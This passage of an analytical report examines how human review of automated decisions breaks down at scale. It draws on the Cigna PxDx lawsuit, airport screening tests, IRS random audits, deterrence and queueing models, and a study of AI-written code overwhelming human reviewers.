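Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give ProPublica further details. It also said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that no patient goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim, that PxDx does not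 use AI or an algorithm, and that the government's health programmes have long used similar reviews. However, ProPublica reports that the programmes' automatic system rejects claims for wrong billing codes, not on medical grounds.

Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for measuring oversight. If doctors signed without opening the files, these were automated decisions either way.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled that three of them could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that their claims had not gone through it and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Patients apparently cannot easily tell how an insurer reviewed their claims.

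Judge Drozd allowed another part of the case to continue. Cigna's health plans promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that PxDx complied because Cigna's doctors control it. Drozd rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He wrote that the patients had "adequately alleged" a breach of duty, which is how courts describe claims they have not yet tested against evidence, although Hilton calls the decision a partial summary judgment. Drozd therefore settled what the plans' wording means but did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had approved denials without reading them. He gave the patients 21 days to file an amended complaint.

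### What an average review time hides

Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim is an average, while the 0.43 seconds per bird in poultry plants is close to the most time an inspector can give any one bird, because the line moves steadily. If a doctor signs 50 denials in ten seconds, the average is a fifth of a second per claim, even though the doctor hasn't looked at any claim individually. Reading one claim closely would raise the average for the whole batch without helping the other 49 patients.

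The invented benefits agency faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its average of 27 seconds per decision would be the same whether reviewers glanced at every case, spent 45 minutes on each case in a random 1% sample, or concentrated on the decisions with the highest stakes. With the last approach, they could spend 45 minutes on each of the 50,000 decisions that end someone's payments and five minutes on each of the 450,000 adjustments, but they would not review the 9.5 million confirmations.

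| How reviewers spend their time | Average | Median | Cases with under a minute | Average when payments end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on every case | 27 seconds | 27 seconds | 100% | 27 seconds |
| On a random 1% | 27 seconds | 0 | 99% | 27 seconds |
| According to stakes | 27 seconds | 0 | 95% | 45 minutes |

The median review time, which half of all cases fall below, shows whether the typical case got any attention. It would have immediately exposed batch approval at Cigna. But it is also zero for an agency that sensibly ignores routine confirmations, so the median alone can make good practice look bad.

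The share of cases reviewed in less than a minimum time is more useful if the agency sets that minimum by type of case. For example, it might decide that nobody can read a file on ending payments in under ten minutes, and report how many of those decisions reviewers approved faster than that. Only the average time by stakes column in the table clearly separates the third agency from the other two. An agency that publishes one figure for review time should therefore choose the average time spent on the decisions that could do the most harm.

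Even these figures measure how long a file was open, not how long someone read it. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. If managers enforce a ten-minute minimum, some reviewers will wait until the time is up and learn nothing more about the case. Very short review times can reveal checks that could not have been real, since nobody can assess a medical claim in a fifth of a second, but longer times are much weaker evidence that a check was careful.

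### Planted errors

Planting known errors among the real cases is the most direct way to measure the detection rate. If the agency plants 200 wrong decisions and its reviewers catch 160, the rate is 80%. The margin of error for a test of that size is about five or six percentage points either way, so a smaller test would be of little use for detecting a modest decline.

Airports routinely test their screeners with fake threats. Software can insert the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, record whether the screener reacts, and then reveal that it was a test. Investigators also carry mock weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners caught only about 4% of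 the attempts, even though every passenger and bag goes through screening.

The result was alarming, but it does not mean that screeners miss 96% of all weapons, because the undercover teams knew the system and were trying to beat it. A traveller who has forgotten about a pistol makes no effort to hide it. A detection rate from planted errors always depends on how hard those errors are to find. The benefits agency should plant copies of mistakes it has made, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and report the detection rate separately for each kind.

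Planted errors can also change how reviewers behave. Reviewers who know a test is under way will probably look harder, and frequent planting makes errors less rare, which by itself makes people better at finding them. Airports can treat this as a benefit, because regular test images keep screeners alert. But the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate in parts of the office without planted errors. The agency must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, so that a test never stops a real person's payments.

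A small test of this kind could settle the factual dispute about PxDx. Cigna could add claims that plainly deserved payment to the batches awaiting denial. If its doctors were examining the claims, they would remove most of the added ones. FSIS could put marked defective carcasses on lines running at 140 and at 175 birds a minute and compare how many the inspectors stopped. The plant would have to recover every marked carcass. The comparison would show whether inspectors catch fewer defects at the higher speed, which the *Salmonella* study could not.

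### Blind second review

A second review of a sample of cases looks for real mistakes, so nobody has to invent realistic ones to plant. The review should be blind, so that the second reviewer does not know what the first decided. Otherwise the second reviewer may easily read the file looking for reasons to agree, particularly if the first is a colleague or a superior.

The sample has to include cases that the first reviewer passed, since those contain the missed errors. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person needs to decide who was right. The agency can then calculate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which is how often the first reviewer objected to a correct decision. The Patent Office similarly checks part of an examiner's work for missed grounds for rejection and for unreasonable rejections.

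A second review improves on the first only if it is more thorough or at least brings a fresh view. FSIS inspectors take ten birds at a time off the line and check them for visible contamination and other defects. If they did this with birds the line inspector had already passed, and FSIS published the results by line speed, the public would have some idea of what inspectors miss at 0.43 seconds per bird. A second inspector who also had 0.43 seconds would add much less.

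### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate the total number of errors, even if neither reviewer is reliable enough to serve as the standard for the other. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Let reviewer A find $n_A$ errors in a set of cases and reviewer B find $n_B$ in the same set, with $m$ errors that both found. B's errors serve as a test for A. Of the $n_B$ errors that B found, A also found $m$, so A's detection rate is about $m/n_B$. If A found $n_A$ errors at that rate, the total number is about

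$$\frac{n_A}{m/n_B} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, independently examine the same 1,000 benefit decisions. A finds 40 errors and B finds 30, including 24 that A also found. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50 errors. A caught 24 of the 30 errors B found, a detection rate of 80%, and B caught 24 of the 40 A found, a rate of 60%. Together they found 46 different errors, so about four remain that neither noticed.

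The calculation assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently, so that A is no more likely to find an error B found than one B missed. This is seldom true, because some errors are more obvious than others and both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones. This increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total too low.

The worst case is a mistake that both reviewers share. Suppose the agency has misunderstood a rule, and this causes another 20 errors in the 1,000 decisions. Neither reviewer notices them, because both learned the rule from the same manual. The counts are still 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate is still 50, but there are really 70 errors and A's detection rate is 57%. Adding reviewers who learned from the same manual would not correct this. The Ombudsman's 2017 review of Centrelink likewise did not expose the unlawful method behind the debts.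 To find such errors, an agency needs a reviewer who works from the law itself.

The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on income and B on housing costs, they will find few of the same errors even if each finds nearly all the errors in their own area. When the overlap is small, chance matters a great deal. If A and B had found 20 errors in common instead of 24, the estimate would have been 60. False alarms will inflate the total unless someone confirms that each reported error is real.

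### Choosing a review time

These methods are more useful when an agency repeats them with reviews of different lengths, because it can then measure how much less reviewers catch when they work faster. Neither the poultry study nor Cigna's spreadsheet can show this. The table gives invented results for the benefits agency, with the same 75,000 hours and 5% error rate as before and cases chosen at random.

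| Time per case | Cases reviewed | Errors in those cases | Detection rate | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | 10 million | 500,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 5 minutes | 900,000 | 45,000 | 10% | 4,500 |
| 10 minutes | 450,000 | 22,500 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 20 minutes | 225,000 | 11,250 | 64% | 7,200 |
| 45 minutes | 100,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 |

With these detection rates, ten-minute reviews find more than twice as many errors per hour as 45-minute ones, although each review is only half as likely to catch an error. Reviews of 27 seconds find almost nothing, because the reviewer barely has time to open the file. Errors found per hour depend on the detection rate divided by the review time, which here is highest somewhere between 27 seconds and 45 minutes. If the files were longer and nobody could spot a mistake in the first half-hour, 45-minute reviews would find the most errors per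 hour.

The ten-minute review also covers 350,000 more cases, nearly all of them correct decisions that a hurried reviewer might overturn. If reviewers wrongly reversed 2% of correct decisions, they would create about 8,600 new errors while fixing 9,000. If reviewers taking 45 minutes a case wrongly reversed 0.5%, they would create about 475 while fixing 4,000. The slower review would then be far better for claimants, but an agency that measured only the errors its reviewers caught would choose the ten-minute review.

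## How much checking is needed as decisions multiply

When an agency's caseload grows a hundredfold, it needs hardly any more reviews to estimate its error rate, but a hundred times as many to correct the same share of its mistakes. The number needed to deter cheating is harder to work out, because it also depends on the penalty and on how many people are willing to cheat. The examples from here on assume that the invented benefits agency gets 2% of its decisions wrong, rather than 5%, and that its reviewers still find 80% of the errors in cases they review for 45 minutes.

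### Estimating an error rate

Start with reviewers who never make mistakes. If they check $n$ cases chosen at random, and each case has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the share of errors they find will vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. Calling that distance the margin of error, $m$, and solving for $n$ gives

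$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, the required sample size, $n$, is about 3,000. The formula does not include the total number of decisions, $N$, which matters only when the sample is a noticeable part of the caseload. In that case, the sample needed falls to about $n/(1 + n/N)$.

| Margin of error | Sample from 100,000 decisions | Sample from 10 million decisions |
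|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 750 | 750 |
| 0.5 points | 2,900 | 3,000 |
| 0.25 points | 10,800 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 points | 43,000 | 74,700 |

Reviewing 3,000 cases takes 2,250 hours, or 3% of the agency's capacity. Greater precision and detail require many more additional reviews than greater volume does. Halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the sample, and an agency that wanted a margin of half a percentage point for each of 20 benefits would need 60,000 reviews.

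If the reviewers find no errors, this formula is useless because it gives a margin of zero. The agency can instead calculate the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. At an error rate of $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an error rate of about $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After 3,000 clean cases, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%.

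An error rate of at most 0.1% means up to 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, but up to 10,000 in 10 million. To be equally confident of having no more than 100 errors at the larger volume, the agency would need to review 300,000 decisions and find no errors, which is three times as many as its staff can review. Estimation requires few reviews at high volumes only if the agency cares about the error rate rather than the total number of errors.

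### The tax service's random audits

The IRS estimates unpaid tax using random audits from its National Research Program. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the programme has shrunk. It covered about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2014, and 4,000 for 2021. Even the samples of around 14,000 were only about one in 10,000 of the individual returns filed.

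The smaller samples still give a national estimate, but a less detailed one. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the earned income tax credit, and now it includes fewer than 500. In a simple random sample, the margin of error for an estimated error rate is at most 2 percentage points with 2,500 returns and at most 4.4 with 500.

Errors that auditors miss are probably a bigger problem than sample size. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS found $145 billion a year in tax that individuals had underreported, then raised the figure to $278 billion to allow for what its examiners had missed. This implies that the examiners found only about half of the underreported tax. For people who run their own businesses, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

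The adjustment relies on differences between examiners, so it misses anything that all of them overlook. IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners separately assessed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different problems. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO it was working on a new method and planned to use it in estimates due in summer 2026.

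The invented agency has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its reviewers detected 80% of errors and raised no false alarms, they would report an error rate of 1.6% instead of 2%, however many cases they sampled. The agency can correct the estimate by dividing it by the detection rate, but only if it has measured that rate separately.

### Errors that a sample misses

A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 causes 1,000 wrong decisions a year at the larger volume, but 74% of samples of 3,000 decisions would contain none of them. Under the $3/n$ rule, the agency would need to review about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision caused by the fault.

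If the agency knows in advance which rare cases are risky, it can sample them separately. The IRS has not done enough of this for the richest taxpayers. According to an update to GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2024), IRS officials said in December 2025 that the random audits had low coverage of incomes above $5 million. The programme had also not focused on business profits that are taxed on the owners' returns, which are that group's main source of income.

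Sampling files in batches makes the estimated error rate less precise when errors are clustered. Suppose reviewers choose 30 local offices and read 100 files at each. If errors are concentrated in a few offices, the estimate depends heavily on which offices the reviewers happen to choose. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much more alike two files from the same office are than two files from different offices, and the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about $1 + 99\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the 3,000 files only as informative as about 500 independent ones and widens the margin of error from 0.5 points to 1.2. Drawing the files at random from the whole caseload avoids this problem.

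An annual estimate can also hide a short burst of errors. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 2% to 10% for one week before someone reverses it. The agency makes about 15,400 extra mistakes, but its error rate for the year rises by only 0.15 points, well within the estimate's margin of error. Measuring the rate to within half a point every week would take 156,000 reviews a year, more than the agency can do.

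The IRS's estimates are slow as well as infrequent. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022. When the IRS projected a tax gap of $688 billion for 2021, it assumed that compliance rates had not changed since those earlier years. That assumption may be reasonable for taxpayers' habits, but it is less so for an agency's software, which can change overnight.

### Correcting individual errors

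Suppose an AI system makes $N$ decisions with an error rate of $e$. If reviewers check a random fraction $c$ of them and catch a fraction $d$ of the errors in the cases they check, $N \times e \times (1 - c \times d)$ errors remain. Even if reviewers keep checking the same fraction of cases, that number grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

| | Before automation | After, with 50 reviewers | After, with 5,000 reviewers |
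|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Errors made | 2,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Errors corrected | 1,600 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Remaining errors | 400 | 198,400 | 40,000 |
| Share of decisions still wrong | 0.4% | 1.98% | 0.4% |

How much checking is enough depends on whether the agency wants to limit the risk to each claimant or the total number of mistakes. Hiring 4,950 more reviewers would return each decision's chance of being wrong to 0.4%. Cutting the software's error rate from 2% to about 0.4% would achieve the same with the existing staff. But keeping the total at 400 errors with the existing staff would require software that is wrong only about once in 25,000 decisions.

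If reviewers can pick out cases that are more likely to be wrong, instead of choosing at random, $c$ should be the share of all errors in those cases. Suppose 1% of decisions contain 20% of the errors. Reviewing that 1% would correct 32,000 errors instead of 1,600, although 168,000 would remain.

This kind of targeting ruins the estimate, since 40% of the selected cases are wrong and the agency would learn nothing about the cases it didn't select. It should therefore keep 3,000 reviews for a random sample. The IRS similarly uses both methods. For 2021, according to GAO, it picked 1,500 returns at random from groups that an AI model had helped define, and another 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large change in tax.

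### When one discovery corrects thousands of cases

Reviewers may need to find a fault in a shared rule only once. Suppose half of the agency's 200,000 errors come from a single rule that goes wrong in 1% of decisions. A random sample of 3,000 cases would contain about 30 of these errors, and the reviewers would notice about 24. If the agency then repaired the rule and decided all the affected claims again, the remaining errors would fall from 198,400 to 99,200.

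To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a share $f$ of decisions, reviewers need to check about $3/(f \times d)$ randomly chosen decisions, where $d$ is the chance that a reviewer spots the fault in an affected decision. In this example they need 375 reviews, whether the agency makes 100,000 decisions or 10 million. Catching a common shared fault can therefore take as few reviews as estimating an error rate.

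When reviewers find a mistake, they must trace it to its cause instead of correcting only that file. The agency also needs a record of the software version and data it used for each decision, or it cannot tell whom the fault affected. Even then, it may not have enough data to reach the right answer. Centrelink, for instance, could cancel in bulk the debts it had based on averaged incomes, but it lacked the details to recalculate them.

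Faults in machine-learning models can be harder to repair than faults in written rules, because there may be no single line to change and retraining the model to remove one kind of error can introduce another. Reviewers who share the misunderstanding behind a fault will not find it, however many reviews they do.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a claimant can gain $g$ by making a false claim. The chance of being caught is $p$, and a claimant who is caught loses $F$, which includes repaying the money. The expected profit from cheating is $g - p \times F$, so cheating does not pay if

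$$p \times F > g$$

With random reviews, the chance of being caught is the coverage rate multiplied by the detection rate. At the agency, it falls from 80% before automation to 0.8% afterwards. To deter someone from overclaiming $1,000, the total loss if caught must exceed $1,250 before automation (repaying the $1,000 plus a fine of just over $250) and $125,000 afterwards.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a similar condition for people who could either meet a requirement honestly or fake it. The gain is the difference in cost between the honest route and faking. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsify a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. Faking saves 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection (0.4/2) is enough to deter it.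 The model assumes that applicants know this chance and that costs rise in proportion to how much they improve or fake.

Only the product of $p$ and $F$ matters to someone deciding whether to cheat, so an agency could in theory offset a lower chance of detection with a higher penalty. But higher penalties are dangerous if reviewers sometimes accuse honest people. The invented agency's reviewers examine about 98,000 correct decisions a year both before and after automation. If they wrongly treat 0.5% of these as false claims, they accuse 490 honest people a year, and the amount each person stands to lose rises from $1,250 before automation to $125,000 afterwards.

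Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that is not harmed by false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties with more detection. They also find that checking more than is needed to deter cheating makes people worse off overall, because it adds false accusations without preventing any more cheating.

The condition assumes that people know the real risk, but in practice they act on the risk they perceive. Classic deterrence theory holds that the speed of punishment matters too, as *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* explains. An agency's coverage could therefore collapse some time before claimants notice and change their behaviour.

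### Penalising a decision or a whole system

A company that runs automated software makes many decisions under the same policy, which gives a regulator another option. Suppose an insurer's software underpays each of 10,000 customers by $10, for a total gain of $100,000. A regulator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of auditing any given decision and always recognises an underpayment. The chance that it audits at least one is

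$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If the law penalises each underpayment separately, the penalty must exceed $100,000 to outweigh a $10 gain, which few courts would accept. If one proven underpayment exposes the insurer to a penalty for the whole scheme, a penalty above $158,000, about 1.6 times what the scheme earned, is enough.

The two penalties differ mainly in scale. If the law limits penalties to ten times the gain, the regulator can charge at most $100 for one underpayment. It audits only one underpayment a year on average, so the insurer expects to lose $100 on a scheme that earns $100,000. If the regulator can penalize the whole system instead, the limit is $1 million and the insurer expects to lose about $632,000.

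A penalty on the whole system also becomes more effective as decisions multiply. If the insurer underpays 100,000 customers, the regulator is almost certain to audit at least one of them. But the penalty works only against widespread violations. If the insurer underpays just 100 of its 10,000 customers, the chance of discovery is 1%, and a penalty of ten times the gain is far too small. The regulator also has to prove that the system caused an underpayment and that it was not an isolated mistake.

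### How a fixed staff can lose control

When reviews are random, one person's false claim does not change anyone else's chance of being caught. But punishing someone takes staff time away from other cases, because staff must gather evidence and answer appeals.

Suppose the agency's software flags every false claim, but staff can complete only 1,500 penalty cases a year. If $V$ people cheat, and $V$ is more than 1,500, each has a $1{,}500/V$ chance of being punished. If the penalty is five times the gain, cheating stops paying when that chance exceeds 20%, which happens when fewer than 7,500 people cheat. Above 7,500, cheating pays, and each additional cheat lowers the risk for the others. The agency will tend to end up with either almost no cheating or cheating by everyone who is willing to do it.

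Suppose that before automation, 5,000 claimants would cheat if it paid. Even if they all cheated at once, each would face a 30% chance of punishment, so widespread cheating could not last. If the number of willing cheats grows a hundredfold along with the caseload, to 500,000, widespread cheating can sustain itself, because each person's risk when they all cheat is only 0.3%. Cheating may stay rare at first if few people are already doing it. But a rumour or a temporary staff shortage that pushes the number of people cheating above 7,500 could start a rise that continues after the rumour or shortage has ended.

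Kleiman describes this kind of "tipping" in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), based on a model he built with Beau Kilmer. In the model, greater enforcement capacity can reduce violations and also total punishment, because fewer people need punishing. A temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it tips people back into compliance. The invented agency would need more than 100,000 penalty cases in one year to deter all 500,000 cheats at once, but its usual 1,500 would then be enough to keep cheating rare.

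An agency that cannot make such an increase can concentrate its efforts. *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report submitted to the US Department of Justice, recommends focusing enforcement on particular offences, offenders, times and places, and warning people directly. The benefits agency could announce that it will use all 1,500 penalty cases on one group of 5,000 likely cheats. Their risk of a penalty would rise to 30%. Once they stopped cheating, the agency would have little left to punish and could move on to the next group, provided the first group still believed it would return.

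### Audit policies under a fixed budget

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models how many audits an agency needs to rule out mass cheating. Suppose the highest benefit is $1,000, the next highest is $800, and anyone caught overclaiming loses $2,000. If everyone claims the highest benefit, the agency cannot tell the claims apart and can only spread its audits evenly. A person who should receive $800 gains $200 by overclaiming, so the chance of an audit must exceed 10% to make honesty worthwhile.

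In general, the audit budget must exceed

$$\text{number of claimants} \times \frac{\text{highest payment} - \text{next highest payment}}{\text{penalty for falsely claiming the highest}}$$

At or below that level, it is a stable outcome for everyone to claim the highest benefit, under any audit policy the agency has the capacity to carry out. The threshold rises in proportion to the number of claimants, from 10,000 audits for 100,000 people to 1 million for 10 million. The hypothetical agency's 100,000 reviews are therefore ample before automation and far too few afterwards.

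With a larger budget, the agency can prevent this outcome by committing in advance to move all its audits to claims for the highest benefit if too many people make them. It has to know roughly how many people really qualify, which a random sample can help it estimate. The best policy may still tolerate some overclaiming when stopping it would cost too much.

Das and colleagues assume that audits are always accurate, that claimants know the policy, and that there are so many claimants that no individual affects the total. They also plan for the worst stable outcome, so their threshold shows when mass cheating could sustain itself, not when it will happen.

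A tax authority without the budget to deter everyone can still deter some taxpayers completely. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models firms that lose $\pi$ dollars for every dollar of tax they are caught evading. An audit chance of $1/\pi$ is just enough to make evasion unprofitable, and a smaller chance does not deter them. In the standard case, the authority should therefore audit firms at exactly that rate if they report profits below a cutoff set by its budget, and not audit firms that report more.

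For example, if the penalty is twice the evaded tax, the authority must audit half of the reports below the cutoff. With enough money to audit 1% of firms, it can set the cutoff at the profit level that 2% of firms fall below, and deter firms from underreporting below that level. Firms that earn more will report exactly the cutoff, so they still pay tax on that amount. Auditing all firms at a rate of 1% would deter none of them. If the number of firms grew a hundredfold and the budget did not, the authority should keep the 50% audit rate and lower the cutoff until only 0.02% of firms fell below it.

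The main finding of Hämäläinen and colleagues concerns information that firms report about themselves. If research spending attracts fewer audits than other spending, firms will relabel their spending as research. To prevent this, every report below the highest cutoff must face either an audit of profits or a cheaper check that the label is correct. Using labels without checking them can work worse than ignoring them. The basic model assumes accurate audits and penalties proportional to the tax evaded.

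### What firms learn when no audit comes

Violations can also spread because firms conclude that the regulator is weak. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can do the job. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A functioning inspector can choose how hard to try, and audits more often than a constrained one even with little effort. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

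In one of Lukyanov's examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one that tries its hardest audits 80% of the time. The firm initially thinks the inspector is equally likely to be constrained or functioning. If it assumes that a functioning inspector would try its hardest, it puts the chance of an audit at 41%. That estimate falls to 15% after one period without an audit and to 5% after two. A firm that cared only about immediate profit would break the rules once its estimate fell below 22%.

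Firms in the model also care about the future, because a detected violation ends the relationship and all later profits. Lukyanov proves that after a long enough run without audits, every firm willing to cheat will still do so, even while a functioning inspector works as hard as possible. In this capacity trap, the inspector's extra effort fails to deter the firm because the firm no longer believes in it. Neither type of inspector has lost any capacity, and violations are not using up anyone's hours.

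The proof shows that the trap is possible but does not show that it is common. For a firm that values next period's profit at 90% of this period's, the proof guarantees the trap only after 575 missed audits in a row. The firm might start cheating much earlier, but the proof does not establish when. It also assumes that the firm can see whether an audit took place and that the inspector's type never changes.

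Even an audit that finds nothing can break the trap, because it shows that the inspector is able to act. Lukyanov also compares inspectorates with the same average audit rate and finds that shifting audits from the functioning inspector to the constrained one keeps firms' expectations of being audited higher during a long period without audits. Under certain conditions this also reduces total harm, but by less than 0.2% in the paper's worked example. An office with a fast-growing caseload may therefore benefit from guaranteeing a small number of visible audits, though the model gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

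### Careless errors and deliberate ones

The formulas for sample size and remaining errors apply to both careless and deliberate errors. But the detection rate may differ, because people who cheat try to hide it. They can also move to whatever the agency checks least, so last year's estimate is a poorer guide to deliberate errors than to careless ones.

The deterrence condition applies only to people who choose whether to break the rules. A claimant who misunderstands a form is not weighing the chance of an audit. If 90% of the agency's 200,000 errors are careless, deterring every cheat would still leave 180,000 errors. Tipping, the audit-budget models and the capacity trap likewise concern people or firms that break rules when they benefit from it. Lukyanov's model also includes firms that always comply, no matter how many audits in a row are missed.

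Audits can reduce careless errors, even though nobody intends them, by giving managers a reason to invest in prevention. Suppose a company could avoid 100 errors by spending $50,000 on software testing. A company that cares only about money will do so if it expects to lose more than $500 per error. If each error has a 0.8% chance of being detected, the penalty for each detected error would have to exceed $62,500.

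It is often hard to tell which kind of error an agency has. GAO reports that the IRS lacks the data to separate wilful evasion from honest mistakes, and that the two can be difficult to distinguish. The direction of the errors offers a clue, because confused claimants should sometimes ask for too little, while cheats ask only for too much. This evidence is imperfect, though, since people are more likely to notice and correct mistakes that cost them money.

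## What happens when decisions outrun reviewers' hours

An agency that reviews a sample of its own decisions can leave the rest unread. But a tribunal has to answer every claim and an insurer has to answer every appeal, so their unfinished cases carry over to the next month.

### How a backlog grows

Let $Q_t$ be the hours of review already waiting at the start of a period, $A_t$ the hours that new cases will need, and $K$ the hours that reviewers can supply. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the next period's backlog as

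$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

The new backlog is the old one plus new work minus capacity, and it never falls below zero.

Suppose the invented agency's software passes 110,000 difficult claims a year to its 50 reviewers, who must settle every one and spend 45 minutes on each. That takes 82,500 hours a year, but the reviewers have only 75,000, so the backlog grows by 7,500 hours, or 10,000 cases, a year. After five years it reaches 50,000 cases. If the inflow then dropped to 95,000 claims a year, the backlog would shrink by only 5,000 cases a year and take ten years to clear.

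A backlog can also appear when there is enough capacity on average, because reviewers cannot save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. Suppose they can work 1,500 hours a week, and new work alternates between 1,000 and 1,900 hours. New work averages 1,450 hours a week, but every busy week ends with 400 hours of it unfinished.

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it:

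$$\text{cases in the system} = \text{cases arriving per period} \times \text{average time in the system}$$

Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average wait. This holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order reviewers take the cases in. Dividing the backlog by the number of cases completed per year therefore gives a rough waiting time. With 50,000 cases waiting and 100,000 completed a year, a new claimant can expect to wait six months. An outsider can make this estimate from two published totals.

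### Why waits lengthen before capacity runs out

Utilisation, $u$, is the share of reviewers' hours that incoming work takes up. The simplest queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around an average of $t$ (technically, they follow an exponential distribution). The average time a case spends in this system, including its own review, is

$$\frac{t}{1-u}$$

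| Utilisation | Multiple of the review time | Time in the system for a 45-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 3.75 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 7.5 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 15 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 75 hours |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% lets the reviewer complete 19% more cases, but each case takes four times as long from arrival to completion. The reviewer's free time, which absorbs bursts of arrivals, falls from 20% to 5%.

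At 95% utilisation, cases would wait much less with 50 reviewers sharing one queue than with a single reviewer, because a case waits only if all 50 are busy. Waits would still rise without limit as utilisation approached 100%. Before automation, the invented agency needed all 75,000 of its reviewer hours to cover every claim. If claims arrived at random, its backlog would never settle at a stable level. To keep utilisation at 90%, it would need 56 reviewers instead of 50.

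### Four ways to respond

An institution that cannot hire enough reviewers can let cases wait, spend less time on each case, examine a smaller share of them, or limit how many enter review. Letting cases wait increases the backlog, while the other three responses reduce the hours of review that new cases require.

Delay works only if the overload is temporary. It is the response outsiders notice most easily, because claimants complain and institutions often publish their backlogs. Shorter reviews are much harder for outsiders to notice, but they can lower quality, as they did at the US Patent Office. Reviewing only some decisions leaves the rest with no human check, and limiting intake may turn away people with a good case. Institutions usually combine several of these responses.

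### A software firm where load per reviewer doubled

The best measured case is an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

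The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from proposing 21 changes a month to 44, and the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and people continued to approve about half of all changes without any comment. The table applies these shares to every 100 changes that developers proposed before the surge.

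| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers' capacity for careful review appears to be fixed, with the extra work going to quick approvals and to software. However, a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the number of comments is only a rough measure of scrutiny.

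He and colleagues measured how long changes took to get through the process, not how long reviewers spent working on them. After allowing for size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes by the same developer in the same month. The slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment had taken at least 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all changes peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because the company was letting more of them skip human review, including through automatic approval. A manager who saw only the overall figure might have wrongly concluded that reviewers had caught up.

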